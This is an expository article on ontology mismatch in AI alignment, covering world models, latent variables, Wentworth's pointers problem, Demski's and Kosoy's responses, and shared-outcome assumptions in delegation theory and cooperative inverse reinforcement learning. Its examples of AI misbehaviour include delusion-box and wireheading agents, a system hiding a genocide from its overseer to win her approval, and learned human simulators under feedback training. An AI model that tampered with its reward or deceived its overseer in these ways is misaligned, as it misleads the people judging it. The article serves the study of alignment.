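# Ontology mismatch between principal and agent world models in defining AI alignment

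## World models, latent variables and utility functions

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. Discussions of the problem usually involve a principal, the person or group whose values the system ought to serve, and an agent, the AI system that acts for them. Both use a world model, an internal picture of the world, to predict what will happen and what their actions will cause. A person's world model includes friends, trees, money and weather. An AI system learns its world model from data, and there is no guarantee that it will contain the same things.

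A world model's ontology is the set of variables, objects and categories it contains. An ontology mismatch occurs when the principal's and agent's ontologies differ. This matters because people state what they want in terms of their own ontology. If the agent has no variable for something the principal cares about, or categorizes it differently, then "the agent wants what the principal wants" no longer has a clear meaning. Most formal definitions of alignment skip this difficulty by assuming that both parties rank the same set of outcomes.

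### World models

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms hold mental "working models" of the world and use them to try out actions before taking them for real. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, and the model is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. The plan leaves out nearly everything about the room but is enough to determine how the robot should move.

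The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026). Some researchers use the term for a compact representation of the present situation, and others for a system that generates possible futures. For questions about alignment, a loose definition covers both: a world model is the internal representation that a person or AI uses to predict observations and the results of actions.

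Must a capable AI system have one at all? The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that it must, under certain conditions. Their agent receives goals of up to n steps and reaches each of them at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. From the agent's choices alone, their algorithm recovers the probability P of moving from one state to another, with an error of at most

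√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens half the time, and an agent is 90% as reliable as the best possible agent on goals of up to 51 steps, that probability can be estimated from the agent's choices to within about 0.1. However, Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment whose full state the agent can see. The theorem is a good reason to believe that capable agents have world models, but it doesn't show which hidden variables those models contain, and the trouble with ontologies starts with hidden variables.

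### Observables and latent variables

An observable is a variable whose value an agent sees directly. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses Neptune as an example. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, and astronomers first inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. At that point it was a latent variable in their model of the solar system. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, one degree from the calculated position, and it became an observable for him. Whether a variable is latent or observable therefore depends on the observer and the instruments they use.

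In another of their examples, an AI system reads reports from a weather station with three instruments and answers questions about the weather. One question is whether the sun was shining, which none of the instruments records.

```
                 sunshine                    (latent)
               /     |     \
              v      v      v
    temperature   rainfall   wind speed      (observed)
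```

This is a causal graph: the arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Behind the drawing stands a probability distribution, which gives every combination of values of the four variables a probability. The graph makes that distribution manageable. According to Judea Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, each variable needs only a probability conditional on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. For the weather station this gives

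P(sun, temperature, rain, wind) = P(sun) · P(temperature | sun) · P(rain | sun) · P(wind | sun).

If each variable has two values, the factored model needs seven numbers, while a plain table would need fifteen. With thirty instruments, the factored model needs 61 numbers and the table needs more than two billion.

The model also turns observations into beliefs about unobserved variables. Suppose the sun shines on half of all days, and the thermometer reads "warm" on 80% of sunny days and 30% of the others. After a warm reading, the probability of sunshine rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. The arrows also show what happens when someone or something interferes, which a table of correlations does not. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", only the term P(wind | sun) changes. The sun shines as often as before, and a reasoner who knows about the jam ignores the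 gauge and relies on the other two instruments.

### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Many results about translation between world models come with an error term, and two quantities from information theory supply the units.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) gives the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p as −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time about 0.47, and a two-headed coin 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left in Y once X is known, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. In the weather example, knowing the thermometer reading lowers the entropy of sunshine from 1 bit to about 0.81, which removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty.

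Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution Q predicts data that really come from a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone models it as fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits per flip. A typical run of twenty flips is about 1,600 times as probable under the right model as under the wrong one. The measure isn't symmetric, since swapping the two coins gives about 0.74 bits, and it becomes infinite when Q gives probability zero to something that can happen.

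Divergence compares two distributions over the same variable, so it can miss differences between ontologies. Suppose a second weather model replaces "sunny" with "clear" and "hazy", and under each of them gives every instrument reading the same probability as the first model does under "sunny". The two models always predict the same reports, so their divergence on everything observable is zero, but only the second has the distinction that matters to a principal who loves blue skies. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from two reasoners who agree on all the observables in question but may explain them with entirely different latent variables, a worry it traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes a similar problem as well known in machine learning. If the process that turns latent variables into data is flexible enough,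 the data alone do not determine the latent variables. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an agent thinks in human categories.

### Utility, outcomes and regret

A world model represents what may happen, and a utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it would be. The outcome space is the set of these possible outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the apparatus with an umbrella. A walker must decide whether to take one, and the outcome space has three members: free and dry (utility 10), dry but encumbered by the umbrella (5), and wet (0). The probability of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the act makes them:

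EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take it.

Regret measures what a worse choice costs. It is the expected utility of the best available act minus that of the act chosen:

Regret(A) = max EU(B) − EU(A), where B ranges over all available acts.

Leaving the umbrella has a regret of 1, and taking it has a regret of 0. In alignment, we are usually interested in the regret of the agent's choice according to the principal's utility function.

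The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Encyclopedia repeats the example with utilities of 8, 4 and 2, which rank the three outcomes as before, but now leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it. An agent that had learned only how the principal ranks the outcomes could not tell which act to choose. However, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which act is best.

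*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the two-party version. An act is a function from states of the world to a set of consequences C. The principal has a utility function u from C to the real numbers, and the agent has its own utility function v, also from C to the real numbers. The two functions can assign arbitrarily different values to the same consequences, but both are defined on C, so the notation cannot represent a principal and an agent with different sets of consequences.

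### Missing, split and merged variables

In Pearl's chapter, a variable is a partition of the possible states of the world into non-overlapping groups, one for each value. Two world models can fail to match when one divides the states more finely or more coarsely than the other, or has no corresponding partition.

A variable in one world model may be missing from another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. Someone then replaces its physics with quantum mechanics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model, which may contain no reference to them, in which case the utility function lacks an input it needs. The variable can also be missing from the human's model. The essay *The Pointers Problem* gives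 the example of an AI system that asks a premodern thinker to rank possible actions, one of which involves genetic engineering, a concept that nothing in the thinker's world model corresponds to.

A variable may be split into several finer ones. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found this in two early language models, ELMo and BERT. Linguists sort the parts that nouns play in a sentence into a few core roles, such as the doer of an action and the thing it is done to. The categories extracted from the models divided these core roles into many finer ones. Splitting is fairly harmless for a utility function as long as every fine category lies wholly inside one coarse category, because each fine category can then be given the coarse category's utility. Assigning utilities is harder when a fine category straddles a boundary that the principal cares about.

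Merging outcomes does more damage. Suppose the walker's umbrella decision goes to an agent whose model has only two outcomes, "dry" and "wet". The agent has to assign a single utility to "dry", which covers both the walker's "free and dry" (10) and "dry but encumbered" (5). If that utility is higher than the utility of "wet", the agent takes the umbrella whenever there is any chance of rain. This is the right choice at a 60% chance of rain. At 20%, the walker would rather leave the umbrella at home, for an expected utility of 8 against 5, so the agent's choice has a regret of 3. Setting "dry" below "wet" doesn't help either. No utility function over the agent's two outcomes reproduces the walker's choices at both probabilities, because those choices depend on the difference between being free and being encumbered, which the agent's model leaves out.

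### Disagreeing about a value and disagreeing about the variables

Ordinary disagreement is milder than ontology mismatch. Herrmann and colleagues discuss a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains, so it is worth p − x to someone who gives rain a probability of p. At a price of 0.55, a principal who puts the probability of rain at 0.5 declines the bet, and an agent who puts it at 0.6 accepts. They disagree about the value of a variable they share, but they know what would settle the disagreement, and evidence should bring their probabilities closer together.

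Two astronomers in 1846 who placed Neptune one degree apart had an ordinary disagreement about its position. An astronomer whose model of the solar system ended at Uranus had no position for Neptune at all, so there was no third estimate to average with theirs. A goal such as "point the telescope at Neptune" has a definite meaning for the first two, perhaps with some error, but none for the third until somebody adds the planet to that astronomer's model.

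De Blanc makes the same distinction within a single agent, between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about which state the world is in, given a model. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Galle's observation established that Neptune existed as well as where it was, and an astronomer could have included "there is an eighth planet" as a variable from the start. De Blanc considers giving the agent one large model that covers every possibility, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and having the agent extend the utility function to the rest. Disagreements about variables would then become disagreements about their values. But to extend the function, the agent would need to know which states of the large model contain the things the principal had in mind, which is an instance of the pointers problem.

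## The pointers problem and what human values refer to

Before an agent can extend a person's utility function to a larger model, it has to know what the person's concepts refer to in that model. John Wentworth described this problem in *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong that takes its name from earlier posts by Abram Demski. At the time, Wentworth considered this problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment. The essay uses a simple picture of a person so that human inconsistency can't explain the difficulty.

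### Wentworth's argument

The person in the argument is an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Her world model is a causal graph over variables X, and she picks the action a that maximises

E[ u(X) | do(A = a) ],

where E is the expected value under her model and "do" means that she sets the action herself, which affects only what lies downstream of it.

Most of the variables in a person's world model are latent, including the friends, trees and cars she cares about, and more sense data wouldn't determine all of these variables. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

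Her utility also depends on the true values of these variables. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she wants the friend to be alive and happy, which may be true even if she never finds out. Expected utility is only an estimate, and the formula doesn't guarantee that she will later learn her actual utility. Wentworth, reviewing his own essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, imagines customers who pay to have their names etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If someone removes the plaque at the last minute, the customers don't get what they wanted, and they may never know.

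Some of the variables she never even estimates. A programmer can store an infinite list in a small memory by writing a rule that generates the entries and running it only for the entries somebody asks for. This is lazy evaluation, and Wentworth thinks that human world models work in a similar way. It is good enough for making decisions, because a decision only requires comparisons. If

u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

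and an action changes only X₃, she can compare f(X₃) across her options and ignore the rest. She can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. It also follows that her head contains no finished valuation of the world for an AI system to copy.

Other variables refer to nothing. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do. "Tree" is a safer concept because an alien with a very different world model could still notice the pattern, since examining one tree helps to predict the next. Natural latents are a later attempt to say when two models must share a concept in this way. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another world model, correspond to the person's latent variables, if any do.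 It also includes saying what "correspond" means.

If a physician in 1600 wants a patient's humours to be in balance, an AI system meant to help her has two bad options. If it evaluates actions with her model, it predicts badly and may recommend bloodletting. If it uses modern medicine, its model contains no humours, so her utility function doesn't assign a value to anything. Wentworth compares the second option to imitating grep, a program that searches text, without having any text.

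Jacob Steinhardt had earlier warned that a person's values are a latent variable in the AI's model, so flaws in the model can distort them. Wentworth's problem is worse because it remains even if the AI's model is perfect. The inputs to the utility function come from the person's model, which the AI's designers don't get to choose.

### Defining utility over sense data

The argument depends on the claim that people care about the true values of latent variables, which some readers of the essay denied. One suggested that we want our friends to be happy, not just seem happy, because we would eventually discover the pretence and be upset. The plaque example answers this well, because the customers need never find out. Another pointed out that rich people claim to value the happiness of distant strangers but give them very little. That is evidence that they care less than they claim, but it doesn't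 show that they care about their own impressions instead.

If these readers were right, we could easily avoid the problem by defining utility over observations or a reward signal, which would leave no latent variables to translate.

Ring and Orseau worked out what an agent with such a utility function might do, and Bill Hibbard retells their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent may use a "delusion box", a device that rewrites its observations before they reach it. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Choosing the box yields a reward of 1 if it exists, so this choice is worth at least p. Declining yields some average reward r, below 1, if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so declining is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent is therefore bound to prefer the box whenever

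p > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent chooses delusion once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it is certain that the box exists, it chooses delusion for any r below 1.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) includes a person in its model. A principal with utility function u* observes the state s of the world and issues the reward u*(s). The agent receives d(u*(s)), where d depends on the state and represents any tampering with the reward before it arrives. For example, a chess judge may issue 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an agent that has modified its reward sensor receives 1 every time. The error in this model occurs between the principal and the agent. However, the principal observes the state of the world directly, which Wentworth's person can't do.

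A cleverer proposal is to replace u with its expected value given what the person observes and does:

û(o, a) = E[ u(X) | o, a ].

Wentworth noted, in reply to a comment, that û depends only on observations and actions and leads the person to the same choices as u. But the expectation in û comes from her model, so an AI system that receives û treats her guesses as goals.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, describes a drawback of this replacement in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. It preserves expected utility but not regret, which here is how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true environment from the start. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to protect people in Africa from malaria, usually without seeing the result. Suppose she can give to either of two charities, and she knows that exactly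 one works but has no idea which. Under u, a donation is worth 1 if the charity works and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.5. Its expected regret compared with a donor who knows which one works is also 0.5. Under û, a donation to either charity is worth 0.5, so the regret is zero, and an AI system that knew which charity worked would have no reason to prefer it.

Kosoy's own proposal allows reward to depend on hidden states if some experiment could give an unbiased estimate of the reward. Such a reward makes sense in any ontology, because it refers only to what someone would observe in that experiment. Alice's donation qualifies, since people can measure whether malaria kills fewer children. The condition excludes a ghost that never makes an observable difference, which no agent could learn to serve. This seems the best attempt to tie utility to experience, though somebody still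 has to convert "people saved", as Alice understands it, into the right experiments.

Hibbard preferred to compute utility from the agent's model of its environment, so that the agent gains nothing from a delusion box. He concedes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the model then become errors in the utility. The pointers problem also remains, because the computation has to locate the things people care about inside a model that the agent learned by itself.

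### Optimising the person's own estimate

An AI system could instead aim at the person's judgement of how good things are. In Wentworth's first failure case, the system shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One has an ongoing genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one.

Some made-up numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose she assigns a utility of 0 to a world with a genocide and 100 to a world without one. She thinks there is a 2% chance of a genocide, and that the pictures would reveal it half the time. After seeing clean pictures, she lowers the probability to about 1%, so her estimate of the world's utility is 99. If a genocide is under way, the system can bring her estimate to 99 either by stopping the killing or by keeping the graves out of the news without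 her knowledge. The true utility is 100 if it stops the killing and 0 if it censors the news, but censorship is probably easier.

The same gap appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's choices between outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers a learning algorithm that knows the full sequences of states s and s′, while the person choosing between them sees only observations o and o′. Unless the algorithm also knows what the person saw, it can infer only an average over the possible observations:

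P(s preferred to s′) = E[ P(o preferred to o′) ].

If both sequences produce the same observations with the same probabilities, this average is one half, as if the person had compared a sequence with itself. Training on such choices could produce a human simulator, a system that predicts what people will conclude from the visible evidence.

Wentworth then drops the pictures and has the system list the actions it could take, which the person ranks directly. This amounts to maximising expected utility under her model, and it would work if she had an accurate model and unlimited computing power. Real people can't trace all the effects of an AI system's actions, and what they do predict may be wrong. Some actions have no place in their model, just as genetic engineering has no place in the premodern thinker's. It is also hard to say what an accurate model would be. We normally check a model against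 observations, but here its latent variables have to be right, and some of those may not correspond to anything in the world.

Wentworth's third case, people she will never affect, counts against having the system ignore her verdicts and infer her values from her behaviour. Her choices depend only on things she can influence, so they don't reveal how much she values the happiness of people she can't influence. One reader replied that her donations, votes and campaigning would show it. Wentworth answered that if she can give a dollar to any one of n people, her choice shows whom she ranks first but not how she ranks the others. The reader's method also requires a list of everyone whose happiness might count, and "everyone who counts" is another latent variable in her model.

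Wentworth acknowledges that the genocide case differs from the others in one respect. If we complain that the system served a person's estimate of her utility instead of her real utility, we assume that the real utility exists. This assumption is plausible for a genocide but in doubt for the happiness of ghosts.

### Demski's variants

Readers interpreted the essay differently, and in January 2021 Demski published *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* to separate the interpretations. The post describes five problems. The first is amplified values: people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values, so someone has to say what a better evaluation would be. The second is compressed pointers: designers can't write out human values in full and need a short specification that gets a system to learn them. The third is identifiability: people's behaviour fits too many different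 utility functions. The other two are ontology mismatch and the possibility that the AI manipulates people into having values that are easier to satisfy. Demski reads Wentworth as concerned mainly with ontology mismatch and partly with amplified values.

His example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose humans could only ever think of it as one thing, while an AI system trying to help them get rid of it had a detailed model of the separate phenomena and no variable for depression. The system shouldn't try to convince people that their depression is gone, and using their cruder model would make it less effective. Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and in that case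 he wants the system to fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available. Wentworth is more optimistic and expects a general method of matching concepts to be possible, as long as it can report an error when there is no match.

Demski would start from what people believe. They can come to think that the system estimates depression more accurately than they do, much as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The system should then use whichever models best track the things people care about, by people's own standards. Its estimates should correlate with the truth, because if designers aimed for a correlation with people's estimates instead, the system could achieve it by fooling them. People therefore need a reason to trust the system other than its agreement with them, and Demski suggests that they could also inspect its design. That helps only if they can understand the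 design well enough, because a system able to fool them about depression might also fool them about its own reliability.

Demski also revised the ghost example, because one could answer the original by saying that if there are no ghosts, nobody need worry about their happiness. In his version, people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by appealing to the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation, drop every value they had explained by ghosts, or try to work out which ones they would have come to hold anyway. They don't trust their first reaction and need philosophical help to decide.

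Jozdien (2024), in *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, describes a case closer to real history, in which an 18th-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat asks whether animals have souls. The altruist could disregard animals altogether after a plain "no", and might not understand a lecture on theories of moral status.

One commenter found Demski's ghost example contrived because most of what a person values, such as protecting her family, doesn't depend on whether ghosts exist. That seems right about ghosts, but Demski elsewhere raised the larger worry that almost nothing people value is "real" in the sense of being a basic ingredient of physics, so an AI system could predict well without representing any of it. Another commenter replied that someone can want more tables even if tables aren't real in that sense. This explains why wanting tables can be reasonable, but an AI system without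 the concept of a table still has to identify them.

Concepts can also shift without any discovery of this kind. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), "helpfulness" becomes a different concept once the world is full of AI-generated misinformation, and retraining on new preference data doesn't solve the problem because people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary. The claim about retraining looks too strong, since people also revise their vocabulary, though perhaps too slowly.

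### Having a concept and pursuing it

A commenter named Richard raised the most important objection to Wentworth's essay, asking why the pointers problem remains if a very capable AI system will probably understand what people mean by their English words. Wentworth answered that the system also has to do what people mean. Suppose training has taught it to maximise how often a person presses a button, and she promises to press it if the system designs a fusion power generator. The system may know exactly what she intends and still deliver a design with side effects she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

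Richard replied that this was a different problem. The essay defines the pointers problem as finding the variables that correspond to a person's concepts, whereas getting a system to care about those variables is a problem of motivation. He imagined an alien who comes to share the human concept of happiness after a long conversation but does not care whether humans are happy. This differs from the problem with a child who believes in ghosts. The pointer needed would also vary with the listener. An obedient alien needs only a precise English phrase, while another might need labelled examples or surgery on the right cluster of neurons.

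Wentworth maintained that these cases share the pointer problem, which is to specify what one means well enough that the specification could be used to get an AI to do it. The phrase has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the examples have to reward only the intended thing, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. Part of the problem is whether a concept has a referent at all. Wentworth excluded the separate problem of making a system follow the specification.

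Richard's distinction is useful because different evidence bears on each part. A later commenter argued that language models had more or less solved the problem, since one that controls a robot will pass the butter on the table when asked to pass the butter. That is decent evidence that such systems have the concept of butter and that training can get them to act on it in ordinary cases. It is weaker evidence about concepts for which people and AI systems use the same word differently. Another participant suggested that an AI's concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient way of doing fusion, while a person's includes the safety features. Nobody would notice the difference until a case arose where one concept applied and the other didn't.

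### Kosoy's restatement

In her review of the essay, Kosoy restated the problem as how to translate a utility function defined on the person's model to the AI's better model. She judged the question important but not very new. De Blanc had asked nearly the same question about a single agent that changes its own model, and proposed a map between the old states and the new ones.

What Kosoy missed in the essay was the person as a learner. People don't have one fixed world model. They have many hypotheses about the world, and their utility function has to apply to all of them. Kosoy's formal version begins with a basic model that has a set of states S₀ and a reward function r on those states. Each detailed hypothesis has its own set of states S and an interpretation map ι from S to S₀. The reward of a detailed state s is then

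r(ι(s)).

In Demski's example, S₀ might contain just "well" and "depressed". A detailed hypothesis includes sleep, mood and appetite, and ι maps every combination to one of the two basic states, so the person's utility function still applies whichever hypothesis is true.

The map must also be consistent with change over time, so that detailed states develop only in ways the basic model permits. Kosoy therefore keeps the basic model loose, with a range of probabilities for what happens next instead of a single figure. She takes the mathematics from infra-Bayesianism, which she described in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. The basic model never changes, so it can accommodate the absence of ghosts only if S₀ already includes a state without them. Otherwise, the person can't even consider a hypothesis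 without ghosts.

To transfer a person's utility function to an AI system, Kosoy follows Demski in also giving the system her prior, meaning her beliefs before she sees the evidence. Demski argues that a shared utility function isn't enough for trust. If the system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, she has good reason to reject its plans. Many readers disliked the idea of building human beliefs into an AI because those beliefs are often bad. Demski clarified that he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection.

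According to Kosoy, a system with the person's goals and prior can still do better than she does because it can see and do different things. In particular, it has access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than she can. Kosoy leaves open what the system can guarantee when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ in reward, as the two weather models did for the principal who loves blue skies.

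## Alignment definitions that assume a shared set of outcomes

Most formal definitions of alignment leave out the map between the principal's and the agent's world models. Kosoy's restatement explicitly includes it, and a small medical example shows how much depends on it.

### A patient who wants to be well

A patient's model describes her health with one variable, which is either "well" (utility 1) or "ill" (utility 0). The AI system that chooses her medicine uses two variables, whether she carries a virus and whether she has symptoms. In its training data, everyone had both or neither. She currently has both.

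The system can give her one of two drugs. A painkiller removes the symptoms with probability 0.9 and leaves the virus. An antiviral removes both with probability 0.7 and otherwise removes neither. The system's model therefore predicts:

| Result | Painkiller | Antiviral |
|---|---|---|
| No virus, no symptoms | 0 | 0.7 |
| Virus, no symptoms | 0.9 | 0 |
| Virus and symptoms | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If "ill" means carrying the virus, the painkiller has an expected utility of 0 and the antiviral 0.7, so choosing the painkiller has a regret of 0.7. If "ill" means having symptoms, the painkiller is the best choice, with an expected utility of 0.9, and the antiviral has a regret of 0.2. A system that chooses the painkiller is therefore either perfectly aligned on this decision or as misaligned as the decision allows, depending on how "ill" is translated, and the definition of regret doesn't supply that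 translation.

The data don't determine it either. In the data, people with neither condition are well and people with both are ill. The other two combinations never occurred, and each could count as well or ill, so four translations fit the data equally well. Neither drug can produce symptoms without the virus, so this decision depends only on how the patient values an infection without symptoms. If its utility is t, the painkiller has an expected utility of 0.9t and is better than the antiviral when t is above 7/9, or about 0.78. But a patient who has never distinguished the virus from the symptoms has no existing value for t.

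The system could hedge by choosing the drug whose worst regret across the translations is smallest, which is the antiviral, at 0.2 against 0.7. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), an economic analysis of how much discretion a principal should give a better-informed agent, uses a similar rule. Its principal has no reliable probabilities for the states that may arise, so she minimises the largest regret she could suffer in any of them. She still needs to know how much she would like each result in each state, which the patient doesn't know. Hedging across translations also requires a list of them, which is short here because the system has only two variables. With ten yes-or-no variables that had always moved together, the data would leave 1,022 combinations open, and there would be 2 to the power of 1,022 possible translations.

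### Delegation and the shared set of consequences

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should let an agent decide for her. Their framework has a shared set of consequences, C, and one finite set of states, Ω. The principal has probabilities π over these states and a utility function u. She is unsure what the agent believes and wants, so the agent's probabilities P and utilities V can vary from state to state. She "values" the agent if, in every decision problem, she expects the agent's choice to be at least as good for her as any act she could pick herself.

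If the principal and agent share a utility function, this amounts to what Kevin Dorst and colleagues called total trust in 2021. Whenever the principal learns that the agent's expected value for some quantity is at least t, her own expected value for it must then be at least t too.

Theorem 3.4 covers agents with other utility functions. Write [ω] for the set of states in which the agent has the same beliefs and utilities as in state ω. Under some conditions on the agent and the available acts, the principal values the agent if and only if, for all acts a and b and every state ω,

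E_π[ u(a) | [ω] ] > E_π[ u(b) | [ω] ] implies E_ω[ V_ω(a) ] > E_ω[ V_ω(b) ],

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E_ω the agent's expectation in state ω. Suppose she found out exactly what the agent believes and wants. If this would lead her to prefer a to b, the agent must prefer a to b too. The theorem also restricts beliefs: if the agent considers event X more probable than event Y, then she must consider X at least as probable as Y once she knows the agent's beliefs and utilities. Handing over every decision therefore requires nearly perfect alignment.

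Handing over a narrow class of decisions requires much less. Suppose a principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will face a single bet on it at an unknown price. The agent will report a probability of either 60% or 40%, and she considers it so underconfident that a report of 60% would make her certain of rain and a report of 40% would make her certain of a dry day. She loses nothing by delegating the bet, whatever the price. Yet if the price is 0.9 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, an agent that reports 60% will decline, while she would want to accept if she knew its report.

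Although the theorem compares preferences over acts, the two parties must share states and consequences, because an act in this framework is a function from Ω to C. It isn't enough for the patient and the system to rank the same bottles on the shelf. The proof also relies on combining acts. A condition called richness guarantees that if two acts are available, so is the act that follows one of them when a given event occurs and the other when it doesn't. An example is "the antiviral if she carries the virus, otherwise the painkiller". The patient can't evaluate this act, because her states don't separate the virus from the symptoms. The part of the theorem about probabilities also assumes that both parties judge the same events.

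To apply the theorem to the patient, someone has to choose C. If C contains "well" and "ill", the system needs utilities for things that are not in its model. If C contains the combinations of virus and symptoms, the patient needs utilities for four outcomes but has them for only two. Choosing C therefore means choosing a translation between the two models, and that translation determines whether the system's preference for the painkiller satisfies the theorem's condition.

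Herrmann and colleagues also show that an imperfectly aligned agent can be worth using if it has better options. In one example, Alice faces one of three boxes at random, opens it only if its average payoff isn't negative, and earns about 0.67 on average. Bob follows the same rule but may also face two boxes that always pay, and he earns 1.9 on average. Alice gains by delegating even if Bob keeps 1 for himself each time. The example is convincing for money, which Alice and Bob count in the same way. If they described the contents of the boxes in different terms, Alice couldn't compare 1.9 with 0.67 without first converting Bob's payoffs into her terms.

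### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the shared state

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential earlier definition. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. A robot that simply adopted this function as its own could watch people get coffee in the morning and then try to get coffee for itself. The paper instead describes a game in which the human and the robot share the human's reward, which only the human knows.

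The game has one set S of world states. At every step, both players observe the current state s and choose actions, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions and θ is a parameter that describes the human's preferences. She learns θ at the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the human considered only the first round, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea about θ would conclude only that it is above 0.5, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 in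 the first round, but a robot that takes this as a sign of nearly equal preferences makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. This kind of teaching is the main attraction of the definition, since the human gains by showing what she wants and the robot gains by paying attention.

The teaching works because the human and the robot both count paperclips and staples separately. A robot whose model recorded only the total number of "fasteners" could not distinguish 90 paperclips from 90 staples, however well the human taught it.

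θ could include the translation. In the medical example, it could include whether "ill" refers to the virus or the symptoms, and the system could start by treating both meanings as equally likely. Without further information, the system would give the antiviral, which is worth 0.7 under either meaning. If the patient could tell it which meaning is right, it would always give the better drug, for an average of 0.8, so it has a reason to ask. This is an advantage over a definition that fixes the translation in advance. But the game assumes that the patient observes θ, so she must already know how she values a silent infection. If all she can say is "make me well", the system learns nothing from her answer, because she would say the same thing under either value of θ.

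Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their problem with the one economists study between employers and employees. They argue that employees have desires of their own, whereas a robot is misaligned only because it lacks information, and that if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it in. A patient whose reward function assigns 1 to "well" and 0 to "ill" is a counterexample. Her reward function is completely known, but nobody can program it into the system without first deciding what "well" and "ill" mean in the system's world model.

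Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents an exponentially faster way to solve the game that no longer requires the human to act rationally. The method exploits the human's full information, so it depends even more on her seeing the whole state. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user, Alice, consults several AI models whose designers have their own goals. Alice and the models can have different observations, but there is one state of the world, y, and her utility depends on her action and y.

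### Influence diagrams and the shared graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for decisions and utilities. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) defines the version for several parties, the multi-agent influence diagram, as one graph and a set of agents. Each decision and utility node belongs to one agent. Every agent's utility depends on variables in the same graph, which researchers can use to calculate how rational agents would behave and how changing one variable would affect the rest.

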